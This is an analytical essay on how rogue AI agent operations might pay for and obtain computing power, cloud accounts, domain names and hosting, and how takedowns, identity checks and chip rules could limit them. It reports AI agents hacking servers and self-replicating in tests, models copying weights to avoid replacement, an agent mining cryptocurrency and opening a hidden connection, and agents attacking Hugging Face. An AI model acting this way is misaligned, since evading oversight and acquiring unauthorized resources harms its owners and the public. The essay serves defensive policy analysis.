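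When chip rents rise, a lawful business can try to charge its customers more. An operation funded by fraud presumably already takes as much as it can from each victim, so the increase would come out of its surplus. A long lease would also protect it less. SemiAnalysis tracks rental terms from on-demand to five years, but a price fixed for a year is worth little to a customer who expects to lose the account in three weeks.

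But an agent may need far less computing than eight GPUs. Qu and colleagues cite a figure from the AI developer MiniMax of about one dollar an hour to run its M2.5 model, at least in some configurations. That is about $24 a day, and a 50% markup would add only $12. An illegality markup on computing is a serious burden only for operations that spend much of their revenue on computing. An agent this cheap might also earn much less than $700 a day, and there is little evidence on what either kind of agent would earn.

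### From one instance to many

So far each instance has earned $700 a day no matter how many others are running, which can't be true for operations of every size. An operation would presumably target its easiest victims first, and copies doing freelance work would compete with each other for jobs.

Suppose each extra instance lowers every instance's daily revenue by $0.50, and instances last 20 days on average, so takedowns cost each one $50 a day. At lawful prices, the first instance has a surplus of $170 a day, which falls to zero at 340 instances. With a 25% markup, the first instance's surplus is only $50 a day, and growth stops at 100 instances.

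The markup has made the operation 71% smaller but hasn't stopped it. The $0.50 is a guess. If revenue fell by 5 cents instead, the limits would be 3,400 and 1,000, but the ratio between them would be the same. Like Reuter's theory of illegal firms, this arithmetic is a better guide to relative size than to absolute size.

Two weak measures can also be combined in a similar calculation. If suppliers close accounts sooner, so that instances last 10 days instead of 20, an operation that pays no markup can still grow to 240 instances. With a 25% markup and the old 20-day lifetime, it can grow to 100. With both measures, even the first instance produces no surplus, so the operation can't sustain itself at any size. A chokepoint that only caps an operation may therefore help to stop it if another one also limits it. The two could be quite different, such as a cloud company that closes accounts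 sooner and a payment company that makes it more expensive to pay for new ones.

In Qu and colleagues' analysis, how far the operation would grow depends on whether its copies share a wallet or each keep their own. If each has its own, copies will keep appearing as long as a new one can cover its costs, because most of the revenue it takes away comes from other copies. Growth ends at 340 instances, when none earns a surplus. Copies that share a wallet would do best to stop at 170, where the operation makes $14,450 a day.

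The shared-wallet operation is half as large but probably harder to shut down, because it can build up reserves. The 25% markup still cuts its best size to 50 instances and its surplus by more than 90%, to $1,250 a day. Keeping the money in one wallet also means that it could all be seized at once.

### Stolen computing power

If an operation steals its computing power, C is close to zero, and so is any markup on it. With the example's other numbers, an instance repays a $1,000 setup cost in about a day and a half. The limit on the operation is then whether it can break into new machines as fast as it loses old ones.

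Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, borrow a model from biology to study this. In the model, κ is the average number of agents each member of the population adds when an attempt to get more computing succeeds, and μ is the fraction of agents lost in the time one attempt takes. The population grows if the chance of success is greater than μ/κ. For example, if a quarter of the agents disappear during each attempt and a success adds one agent per member, attempts must succeed more than one time in four for the population to grow.

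If every agent works alone, this threshold doesn't depend on the number of agents. Crawley and Tanaka's main result concerns agents that cooperate on a single attempt. A bigger group is more likely to succeed, so there can be a critical size below which the population dies out and above which it grows, even though each agent is equally capable in both cases. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. The idea goes back to work such as a 1932 experiment in which Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

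The critical size can depend heavily on the rate of takedowns. Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through possible steps, where each further step multiplies the number of paths to try, so extra agents help less and less. Suppose, for illustration, that ten agents succeed 20% of the time and that each tenfold increase in agents cuts the failure rate by a fifth. If takedowns remove a quarter of the agents during each attempt, the critical size is about 20 agents. If they remove half, it is about 1,300.

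This suggests that defenders might not need to find every agent, because a population pushed below its critical size should, on average, decline without further action. The same result also means that a test with a handful of agents could miss the danger from a large group, which worries Crawley and Tanaka. They call their theory a toy and don't intend it for precise predictions. It assumes that the fraction of agents lost stays the same at every population size and that there is always more computing to take. Both assumptions favor growth, because a larger population is probably easier to notice and will eventually run short of machines it can break into.

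### Savings

The formula tests whether an instance earns enough to cover its costs, but an operation with cash reserves can run at a loss for a long time. With a 50% markup and a 20-day average life, each instance in the example loses $70 a day. An operation that had stolen $100,000 could run ten instances for nearly five months.

How long an operation's savings last depends on how it spends them. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, simulated a fleet of file-sharing servers that rent their own successors according to fixed rules. They gave the first server €10,000 and no income. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days, began to shrink on day 49, and was gone by day 153. At the simulated rent of €98 a month, the same money would have kept a single server running for about eight and a half years.

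In another run, Dogariu and Pouwelse gave the fleet an income of ten times the rent, partly to make up for payments that their test network dropped. Nobody took any servers down, and the fleet kept roughly 40 to 80 running for most of the 510 simulated days. The run is therefore not evidence that such a fleet could earn enough to support itself.

It is more useful as evidence about saving. Servers could inherit a tendency to spend more or less cautiously. Those that kept smaller reserves reproduced about 50% faster while there was income, and the cautious ones did not survive better when it stopped. If rogue agents copied themselves in a similar way, those that saved less might eventually outnumber those that saved more, and the operation would have smaller reserves than its past earnings suggest.

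### Takedowns that come all at once

An average instance lifetime of 20 days can describe two very different situations. If 100 instances have separate accounts and fail independently, the operation loses about five a day and spends about $5,000 a day replacing them. If all 100 depend on one account, which its supplier closes every 20 days on average, the average daily cost is the same. But when the account closes, the operation needs $100,000 at once and has no running instance left to do the work.

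The formula gives the same answer in both cases, but in practice an operation of the second kind survives only if it has savings, a copy of the system stored elsewhere, and something that will start that copy. In the example with a 25% markup and separate wallets, an operation with 100 instances just breaks even, so it has nothing to save. An operation can reduce this risk by spreading over many suppliers, but it must pay S for each account and may lose bulk discounts.

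### Goals other than profit

Some operations may not be run for profit. Qu and colleagues note that people may release agents as open-ended experiments, or for ideological or malicious reasons. An agent that only has to keep running needs one instance that earns enough to cover its costs, so a cap on size does not affect it.

An agent that is trying to cause damage may have no revenue, only a budget that it uses up. In the example, $100,000 would run one instance for about 189 days at lawful prices, counting the cost of takedowns, and about 154 days with a 25% markup. The markup shortens the run by five weeks, which is little protection if the agent needs only a weekend to do the damage. A supplier that refuses the first account does more good against such an operation than one that makes the account expensive.

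## Computing power and cloud accounts

To run a language model, an operation mainly needs memory. The model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, have to fit in the GPUs' fast memory. Each parameter takes up about one byte, or two for more precision. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 122 billion parameters and takes up about 122 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs two, which cost about $5.50 an hour to rent at October's price for completed rentals.

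Larger models need several servers. The usual server has eight H100s, with 640 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with ten trillion parameters would fill sixteen of these servers, which would have to pass data to each other for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model processed. If each token takes 32 kilobytes, a link of one gigabyte a second can carry about 30,000 tokens a second, so the model would run, although the chips would be idle much of the time.

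Training a model from scratch is more demanding because the chips have to keep exchanging results. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) says connections in modern data centers typically run at 400 gigabits a second or more, at least fifty times the speed of the link in the example. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

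Electricity hardly limits a small operation. Eight H100s at full load draw about 5.6 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric heaters. Rahman points out that satellites and power-grid monitoring can detect the largest data centers, but that heat and power use would not reveal a cluster of sixteen chips or fewer.

### Hosted and open-weight models

An agent that uses a hosted model needs almost no hardware of its own, since a cheap rented server can run the program that calls the model. But it depends completely on its account with the model's provider. If the provider closes the account and refuses to open another, the agent has to use somebody else's account or switch to a different model.

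No company can do this with an open-weight model, and the publisher can't enforce its safeguards either. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cheap and basic techniques can remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, and whoever runs the model can switch off any monitoring that came with it. The publisher also can't fix weaknesses in copies that others have already downloaded. Trained refusal is therefore a much weaker restraint on an operation that uses open weights.

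An agent running on a hosted model could prepare for being cut off by installing an open-weight model. In tests reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents running on Claude and GPT did something similar. They couldn't copy their own weights, which stay with Anthropic and OpenAI, so they broke into a computer and installed a Qwen model there. The installed model would usually be weaker than the original, but no provider could switch it off.

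In principle, an agent could also build a successor from scratch. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tests models that write the code that defines and trains their offspring, as well as the training text. The models in its first experiments have at most 1.2 million parameters, about 100,000 times fewer than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Training a much more capable model would be expensive. Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost $1.6 million for a training run using less than a third of the computing that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. An operation that only has to keep going would do better to download a finished model.

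### Renting from cloud companies and resellers

A large cloud company can turn away a customer, refuse a request for more GPUs, or close an account. It has the customer's name, payment details, bills, network traffic, and any complaints from victims. It usually doesn't look at what a program does inside a rented machine. Many lawful customers rent GPUs to run language models, so heavy use alone wouldn't look suspicious.

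*How do you shut down an escaped model?*, a question on an online forum, asks whether staff at Amazon's cloud business would take a report of a rogue AI seriously and have the legal right to shut it down. The legal right is probably the easier part. Cloud contracts normally let the company suspend an account that breaks its terms, such as one opened under a false name or used for fraud. Staff wouldn't have to show that the customer was an AI, but they would still have to believe the report and find the right account.

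Resellers and small specialist providers have fewer people to make such checks. At least one renter has described getting three eight-GPU servers without any identity check. The bigger company that supplies a reseller can cut it off, but may not know who the reseller's customers are.

AISI's RepliBench benchmark tests whether models can carry out four stages of replication on their own: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping it running there. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the KYC checks that financial services require. As noted earlier, models could set up cloud servers but had particular trouble with identity checks.

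The main result from 2025, by Air and colleagues, is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of 20 families of tasks. If the attempts are independent, a model can meet that threshold by succeeding only about 7% of the time. A cloud company that blocks applicants after three failures would not allow ten attempts.

AISI later reported results over time for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and stressed that their skills were improving only in controlled, simplified environments. An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent can complete every step. An agent that completes each of five steps 60% of the time completes all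 five in about 8% of tries, and one that always fails the identity check never does. These results are more than a year old, though, and newer models have done much better on related tasks.

An agent may not need to pass a cloud company's identity checks if a person does it first. Hyperdimensional describes people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, either as performance art or because they are sure software can't be dangerous. Such an agent could start with an account in a real person's name, which would pass any identity check the company made, though police could find that person.

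### Decentralized networks

Some markets for computing power run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many independent computers maintain without a company in charge. Owners of machines rent them out for cryptocurrency. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes how an agent can run on such a network. The agent buys the use of a model through an automatic contract and pays from its own wallet. A sealed part of a processor generates and keeps the wallet's keys, so nobody can extract them, including the person who launched the agent. The agent freezes if its money runs out and restarts when anyone adds funds.

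The paper is mainly design fiction about agents whose owners have died, but it draws on a real example. Since 2024, the project Spore.fun has run agents that hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue crypto tokens to fund themselves, and create successor agents. Some of these lines have survived and others have died out. This is some evidence that agents can pay their own operating costs, but weak evidence that ordinary work or crime could support them, because people may buy the tokens out of curiosity about the experiment.

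Hu and Fangting argue that responsibility for such an agent is spread across the providers of its model, the makers of the sealed processors, the computing network and the holders of its tokens, and that none of them can stop it. They point out that halting one rogue program in 2016 took a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network. But a large language model runs on GPUs, not on the ledger, and the owner of each GPU can unplug it. The network may then pass the job to another owner, so a takedown would have to reach many owners at about the same time.

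Suppliers outside the network may be easier to reach. Hu and Fangting expect control to move to the network's boundary, where websites could stop listing an agent and stablecoin issuers could freeze its money. They compare this to quarantining an invasive species that nobody can eradicate. How well this approach works depends mostly on payments.

Some of these networks may not deliver what they advertise. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses a project that promised to let agents run and copy themselves "without centralized gatekeepers". It concludes that the project is probably a crypto scam, but that a working version could plausibly appear within a year. Even a working network would need enough owners of large GPUs willing to rent to strangers, and some lawful customers already can't find large GPUs to rent.

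### Buying the hardware

An operation that owns its machines has no cloud provider that can close its account, but it still needs a seller, a building, a power supply, an internet connection and somebody to plug the machines in. If a courier betrays the operation, it loses a few parcels, but the person who looks after its only server can lead the police to the server.

Buying also ties up a lot of money. Rahman's estimate of $1.6 million covers 32 H100s with their servers and networking, or about $50,000 a chip. Eight would cost $400,000 before electricity, enough to rent the same number for about two years at October's price. That is a very large setup cost in the formula for whether an instance pays its way, and the operation loses it if the police seize the machines. An operation that expects a raid can't plan to use a server for years, as a law-abiding company can, so it has good reason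 to rent.

Older chips lower the cost. Rahman's figures for a large network of A100s, an earlier Nvidia chip that also comes with 80 gigabytes of memory, imply a price of about $14,000 each. One A100 can run Qwen3.6-27B, which is newer and smaller than the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model and did better in Air and colleagues' tests. Few sellers would ask why someone was buying one or two of these chips. After the purchase, the people most likely to notice the operation are whoever houses the machines and victims who complain about activity from the machines' internet address.

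### Stolen machines

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether agents could get computing power by breaking into servers. They gave an agent a single instruction to break into a server, obtain login details, and install a working copy of a model there with the software to run it as an agent. No person helped after that. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. They ran more than 1,000 experiments.

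The table gives the results for a first break-in. Air and colleagues exclude the runs in which the model refused, but the last column counts those as failures.

| Model | What it copied | Working copies, refusals left out | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
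| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

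Refusals cut GPT-5.4's rate by more than half, but they would not lower the rate for an operation that had removed refusals from an open-weight model.

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target server in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse but produced a working copy in only 19%. The agent that broke in had to start a second agent to copy the model, and most failures after the break-in came at this handover. The second agent found the model's files in only about 40% of the runs where the first agent gained control, or 26% of all runs without a refusal. Few runs failed at the later steps of moving the model and starting it up.

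Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could spread further by launching Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. The copies spread from there to machines in the US, Finland and India. Each copy broke into the next machine, installed the model, passed on the original instruction and started the new copy. The three moves between machines took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. At that pace, a chain that never failed could pass through about 27 machines in the day that a host might take to act on a complaint.

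Most chains would fail, however. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19% for the first step, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. With one attempt at each step, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three. Agents can retry, but failed break-ins give defenders more chances to notice the attack.

The targets were also easy, because each had one simple weakness and no other defenses, and the researchers had directed the agent to it. Every machine in the chain had a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which most computers on the internet don't have. These machines are expensive, so their owners have good reason to watch how they are used. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, agents that succeed a third of the time and add one copy with each success would multiply as long as defenders removed fewer than a third of them during each attempt. Against better-defended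 machines, agents would succeed less often, so defenders could stop the growth by removing a smaller share of them.

These experiments measure what agents can do when instructed. Air and colleagues cite some evidence on whether models would copy themselves without being told to. In one study, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computer cluster and were under operational pressure. In another, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that their developer would replace them.

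An agent might also misuse computers it already has access to. Researchers at an AI lab associated with Alibaba found that ROME, an experimental agent they were training, had used GPUs meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, nobody had told ROME to do this, and its task didn't require it. ROME also opened a hidden connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer. The researchers called the behavior a side effect of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for actions that score well.

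The cloud's firewall detected the AI agent ROME after a burst of security violations from the training servers. A supplier can therefore catch an agent without looking for one. But ROME was easy to catch because it probed internal networks and its traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which security systems can recognize. An agent that used stolen GPUs only to run a language model might look like any other program on the machine.

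Agents can steal access to models as well as to machines. In October, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on a malicious agent that searched for language models exposed online to hijack them, and recruited other agents for a cryptomining operation. An agent that hijacks a running model needs no GPU of its own, and the model's owner pays the bill, but an owner who notices the theft can end it by closing off access. A person may still control a malicious agent, so this case is better evidence about where an operation could get computing power than about whether one could last without people.

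The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't look for other machines to run on, Hyperdimensional notes. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A server of their own would have been of little use to them if, as METR concluded, they mainly wanted to understand how their test was scored.

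The incident also suggests that suppliers can be slow to notice misuse. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that OpenAI published in August 2026, OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. That was a week after the attack ended, even though OpenAI owned the machines and had trained the agents. A cloud company knows far less about what its customers run, so it might take longer.

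### Whether computing is easier to police than crime

AI safety researchers have debated whether it would be easier to stop rogue agents from paying for computing power than to stop them from committing crimes. Those who think it would be accept that crime is hard to stop, but they argue that agents on the fringes of society would have to keep fighting off attempts to find them and shut them down. They say growth would make this harder, because an operation with more agents is easier to detect, and one that spends a lot of money has to deceive law enforcement as well as its suppliers. They concede that a superintelligent AI could manage all of this.

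Others reply that a government would have to control everyone who buys or rents an eight-GPU server, and that even a very large model might run on eight to twelve such servers with ordinary connections between them. Many untracked GPUs are already spread around the world, and some countries might keep their rules loose to attract AI businesses. An operation that split into dozens or hundreds of independent cells might survive as insurgent groups and hacker networks have. These researchers concede that governments could limit the scale of rogue operations, and that rogue agents would get far fewer GPUs than lawful companies and would be worse off as governments took more care over new chips.

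The disagreement is mostly about whether governments could eliminate rogue operations, and much less about whether they could keep them small. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication, METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying at large scale, and thought they could obtain computing power without a legal business behind them.

Size is most likely to expose an operation that rents from only a few suppliers. In the worked example, an operation with 100 instances would spend about $53,000 a day on chips at October's price. A supplier would want to know who such a customer was, if only to sell it more. If the operation opened 100 accounts instead, each would spend $526 a day and attract little attention, but the agents would have to pass 100 sets of checks and keep 100 identities separate. Small suppliers that don't check their customers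 remove much of this burden, so a rule that covered only the big cloud companies would achieve much less than one that covered everyone who rents out GPUs.

### The law on computing suppliers

Most laws that mention AI computing concern training. Rahman lists the main ones. From October 2023 to January 2025, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs larger than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers that train with more than 10<sup>26</sup>. None of these rules applies to a rogue AI operation that downloads a trained model and rents eight chips to run it.

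In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule was still only a proposal when the executive order ended a year later. Even in force, such a rule would leave a gap, because an AI agent could sign up as an American.

The planned US restrictions on data centers that serve Chinese firms would also give suppliers a reason to ask who their customers are. But a supplier could conclude that a customer wasn't Chinese without learning whether a person was behind the account.

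Hyperdimensional argues that people should be able to post anonymously on social media but not to open an anonymous account with access to large-scale computing. It proposes an identity system, which nobody has built, that would give every agent a permanent identifier that either links it to a responsible person or marks it as self-sovereign.

AI developers have loosened their own rules on replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy at first required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate autonomously. A 2024 version made this ability a checkpoint that doesn't by itself require stronger safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the policy's thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay a release.

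The strictest proposal for tracking chips comes from MIRI, as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI. A coalition led by the US and China would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the equivalent of two ordinary eight-GPU servers, and would monitor how it was used. Neither government has adopted the proposal.

MIRI's original proposed limit on unregistered computing clusters counted only computing speed, so a cluster of 50 A100s could stay below it and still have 4,000 gigabytes of memory. MIRI amended the limit after Rahman found that developers could train large models on many small clusters linked over the internet. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, so an unregistered cluster could have at most 16 A100s.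 MIRI says this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and requires five times as many sites.

The memory limit matters more to a rogue operation than the speed limit, because memory determines which models it can run. At one byte per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes holds a model of about 1.3 trillion parameters. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs a tenth of that. To run a model of ten trillion parameters without registering, an operation would have to spread it over at least eight sites. The proposal also counts chips as one cluster if their connections exceed 25 gigabits a second, but the link in the earlier example carries only 8 gigabits (one gigabyte) a second. Separate sites working on one task would still break the rules, though MIRI acknowledges that someone caught with one small cluster could deny that it was part of anything larger.

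MIRI expects whistleblowers to expose illegal training networks, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. A rogue operation that rented ten servers would give whistleblowers little to report. But under MIRI's proposal, the data center that owned those servers would have to register, since it would hold far more than 16 H100s. Inspectors would already be watching it, but for signs of dangerous training, so an agent running a model that anyone can download might not stand out.

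## Domain names and web hosting

An agent with a running machine can send messages out, but victims and customers can find it only if it has an address. A domain name such as example.com represents the numerical address of a server. Each domain ending has a registry that keeps the master list of its names, such as VeriSign for .com and the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) for .cn. Registrars sell the names to the public under contract with the registry. The customer then points the name at a server, which usually belongs to a hosting company. Many sites also route traffic through a protection service such as Cloudflare, which filters out hostile traffic and hides the server's location.

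Each of these businesses can remove something different.

| Who acts | What they can do | What the operation keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Take the name off the master list | The server and everything on it |
| Registrar | Put the name on hold, which takes it off the list and blocks a move to another registrar | The server, and any names bought elsewhere |
| Hosting company | Switch off the server | The name, which can point to a new server |
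| Protection service | Drop the site, or tell police where its server is | The name and server, which rivals can now attack |
| Search engine or browser | Hide or block the site for its own users | Everything except some of its visitors |

Losing its domain name does more harm to a site that depends on returning visitors than losing its host, because those visitors have only the old address. ADL, which tracks extremist websites, points out that a site's content disappears when it loses its host. However, an operation that keeps a copy can put the content back within hours.

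Registrars once had wide discretion over complaints. In April 2024 ICANN, the body that accredits them, changed its contracts to require registrars and registries to act promptly when they have good evidence that a name is being used for phishing, malware or networks of infected computers. A few months later it sent the .top registry a breach notice over its handling of such reports. The contracts set no deadline in hours. They don't cover shops that sell fake goods, because that is a matter of site content, and they don't apply to most country domains, such as .ru and .cn.

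### Which crimes need a public address

A fraudulent shop needs an address that customers can find and will trust with a payment. Sites that sell stolen data or criminal services need an address that buyers can return to. A phishing page, which imitates a bank or an employer to collect passwords, needs its address only until it has collected enough of them. Trend Micro, a security company, similarly distinguishes criminals who need short-lived servers, for scanning networks or sending phishing emails, from those who need lasting hosting for the machines that run the rest of their operations.

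Ransomware gangs use leak sites to publish the files of victims who don't pay. The threat works only if outsiders can read the site, but the site can run on Tor, a network that hides a server's location and uses names that no registrar sells. Tor works for a gang that wants a few journalists and victims to visit, but less well for a shop, because most customers won't bother to install the software.

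An agent does not need a website to steal cryptocurrency from a computer it has broken into, extort a company by email, or earn money on a freelance platform. These activities depend on email and platform accounts instead, which a registrar does not control.

### Spam and the price of a name

Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, studied two attempts to keep spammers from getting domain names. For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn name cost one yuan (then 10 to 15 US cents), and buyers had to provide few documents. In December 2009, CNNIC began to demand paper documents, and the lowest price rose to 69 yuan (about $10). Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost at once, but their stock of cheap ones lasted about six weeks. By mid-January they were registering Russian .ru names as fast as they had registered .cn names, and the total volume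 of spam did not change.

The second attempt involved eNom, a large American registrar that critics accused of ignoring complaints about illegal online pharmacies. In September 2010, eNom agreed to act on reports from LegitScript, a company that checks such pharmacies. Liu and colleagues had a list of 1,223 pharmacy domain names at eNom that spammers had advertised in September and October. eNom put 825 of them (67%) on hold. Owners moved another 151 to other registrars, 100 of them within three days in what looks like a planned escape by a single pharmacy network.

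That was a real loss for the spammers, but eNom had sold only 9% of the pharmacy names that Liu and colleagues found. Most of the holds also came late, on December 22, at least seven weeks after the spam that advertised the names. In an earlier study of one spam network, names stayed in use for less than six days on average, so many of the pharmacies had probably made most of their money by then.

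Liu and colleagues conclude that takedowns work only if they come before the criminal would have discarded the name anyway, and if many registrars take part. They think a higher minimum price would slow spammers down if it applied everywhere. The effect depends on how much each name earns. A $10 name that lasts six days costs $1.67 a day, which is negligible for the instance in the worked example that earns $700. The cost would matter to a spammer who uses thousands of names and makes a few sales on each.

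### A bulletproof host's accounts

Bulletproof hosting firms rent out servers and ignore complaints and legal requests. Criminals reportedly pay high prices for the service. The best evidence comes from MaxiDed, a host registered in Dominica that Dutch and Thai police closed in May 2018. In *Platforms in Everything*, Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) worked with the Dutch police to analyze its seized database, which covered seven years of orders and payments.

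MaxiDed, which owned no network, ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers they rented from ordinary hosting companies. Each offer listed the kinds of abuse the merchant would tolerate, and MaxiDed took 20% of each sale. The servers came from 394 hosting companies, most of which presumably did not know about the arrangement. Fifteen of them supplied half the servers sold for abuse, but the merchants could have switched to hundreds of others, so pressure on those fifteen would probably have achieved little.

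Servers were cheap even when the host allowed abuse. The median dedicated server cost $146 a month if the host allowed abuse and $95 if it didn't, a markup of 54%. The median virtual server, which is a share of a machine, cost $35 with abuse allowed and $25 without, a markup of 40%. Only the riskiest uses cost much more, at 3.5 times the median price of a server that allowed no abuse.

This is a rare measurement of the illegality markup. In the worked example, an operation that paid $2.50 an hour for its chips could bear a markup of about 46%, so MaxiDed's rates would have put it close to failure. But MaxiDed rented ordinary servers, not GPUs, and an operation that only needs to host a website would pay $10 a month extra.

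Prices stayed low partly because customers paid in advance and got no refund if the hosting company shut the server down. Customers with riskier plans rented for shorter periods. The median was 31 days for servers that allowed the forged traffic used in some attacks and about 90 days for file sharing. Hosting companies closed 19% of the servers in the riskiest group early, and the median customer who lost one forfeited six days' rent. These losses came to about 4% of the whole group's rent. Even in the group with the highest closure rate, hosting companies closed only 23% of servers early.

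MaxiDed itself made little money. Over seven years it took in $3.4 million and kept about $280,000 before paying its staff, and in 2017 it lost $306,000. Noroozian and colleagues infer that a small rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable. That may be too hopeful, because MaxiDed's owners also ran an illegal file-sharing service that made $4.4 million in profit and never paid the roughly $400,000 it owed for its servers. They could have kept the hosting business running at a loss to support the file-sharing service.

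Customers bought only about a fifth of the abuse-friendly packages offered on MaxiDed, so supply was not scarce. After the marketplace closed, its merchants could still take their servers to another one.

Governments have since tried sanctions, which forbid companies under their jurisdiction from doing business with a host. In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian bulletproof host. In November it sanctioned a British company, Hypercore, which it described as a front that Aeza had used to move its infrastructure after the first sanctions. Aeza reappeared under another name in less than five months, but it then had to persuade new suppliers to deal with it, and suppliers that knowingly do so risk penalties themselves. Sanctions would affect a rogue AI operation only through its host, because sanctioning the agent itself would require a name to list.

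### Seizing DDoS-for-hire sites

The best-measured takedowns are those of booters, websites that sell denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks by subscription for around $20 a month. These attacks flood a victim's connection with traffic until it fails. Booters need a public address because most of their customers are unskilled and many are teenagers.

In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found only a temporary reduction in traffic at a large internet exchange and two internet providers, and one booter was quickly back in business on a new domain. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) used the booters' own attack counters and decoy servers that attackers mistake for useful ones to estimate that the operation cut attacks by a third for at least ten weeks.

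Collier and colleagues found a longer effect from an action that involved no seizures. In October 2016, the owner of HackForums closed the section where booters advertised after a phone call with an FBI agent. Attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks. The booters' sites still worked, but new customers had more trouble finding them. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it closed in 2018.

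The largest operation began in December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then running. Another 13 domains followed in May 2023. American companies, including Cloudflare and the registrar Namecheap, helped redirect the names to a police page. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues hosted that page and logged every visit, as they report in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025).

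| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from buying a new name to return | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Seized domains with a US registrar | 88% | 69% |
| Effect on attacks | Down 20–40% for about six weeks | None that was clear |

Nine of the booters whose domains were seized in May had already lost a domain in December. Their operators had learned to set up a new site faster, and some of the operators affected by the seizures had moved to registrars outside the United States.

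Visitors were slower to return than the sites. The seized domains together had drawn 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Their replacements drew 80–90% fewer, even though most had nearly the same name with a different ending. Booters announced their new addresses on Telegram, so customers who didn't follow a booter there had to search for its new site. Three quarters of the visitors to the police page tried only one seized site.

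Attacks recovered anyway. New small booters opened, and two large ones, which accounted for over half of the attacks booters reported, had survived both rounds of takedowns. The fall may be overstated, because attacks also dropped at Christmas 2021, without a takedown, in two of the four datasets. Vu and colleagues treat 20–40% as an upper bound on the fall. They also say attacks recovered about as fast as in 2018, which is hard to reconcile with the ten weeks that Collier and colleagues measured.

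A single site took a day or two to replace its domain name and far longer to regain its audience. If a rogue operation's sales fell in proportion to its visits, losing 80% of them would cut the revenue of the $700-a-day instance to $140 a day, well below the $480 it spends on chips. A takedown would then do its damage through lost revenue, which the earlier formula leaves out because it includes only what the operation spends on a replacement.

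### Automated registration

An agent could certainly replace a domain faster than the booters' operators did. In May 2023 the median booter was back 42 hours after the seizure but only two hours after buying a new name, so most of the delay seems to have come before the purchase. Vu and colleagues report that some operators waited for days to see what the police would do. Software could cut that delay to an hour or less.

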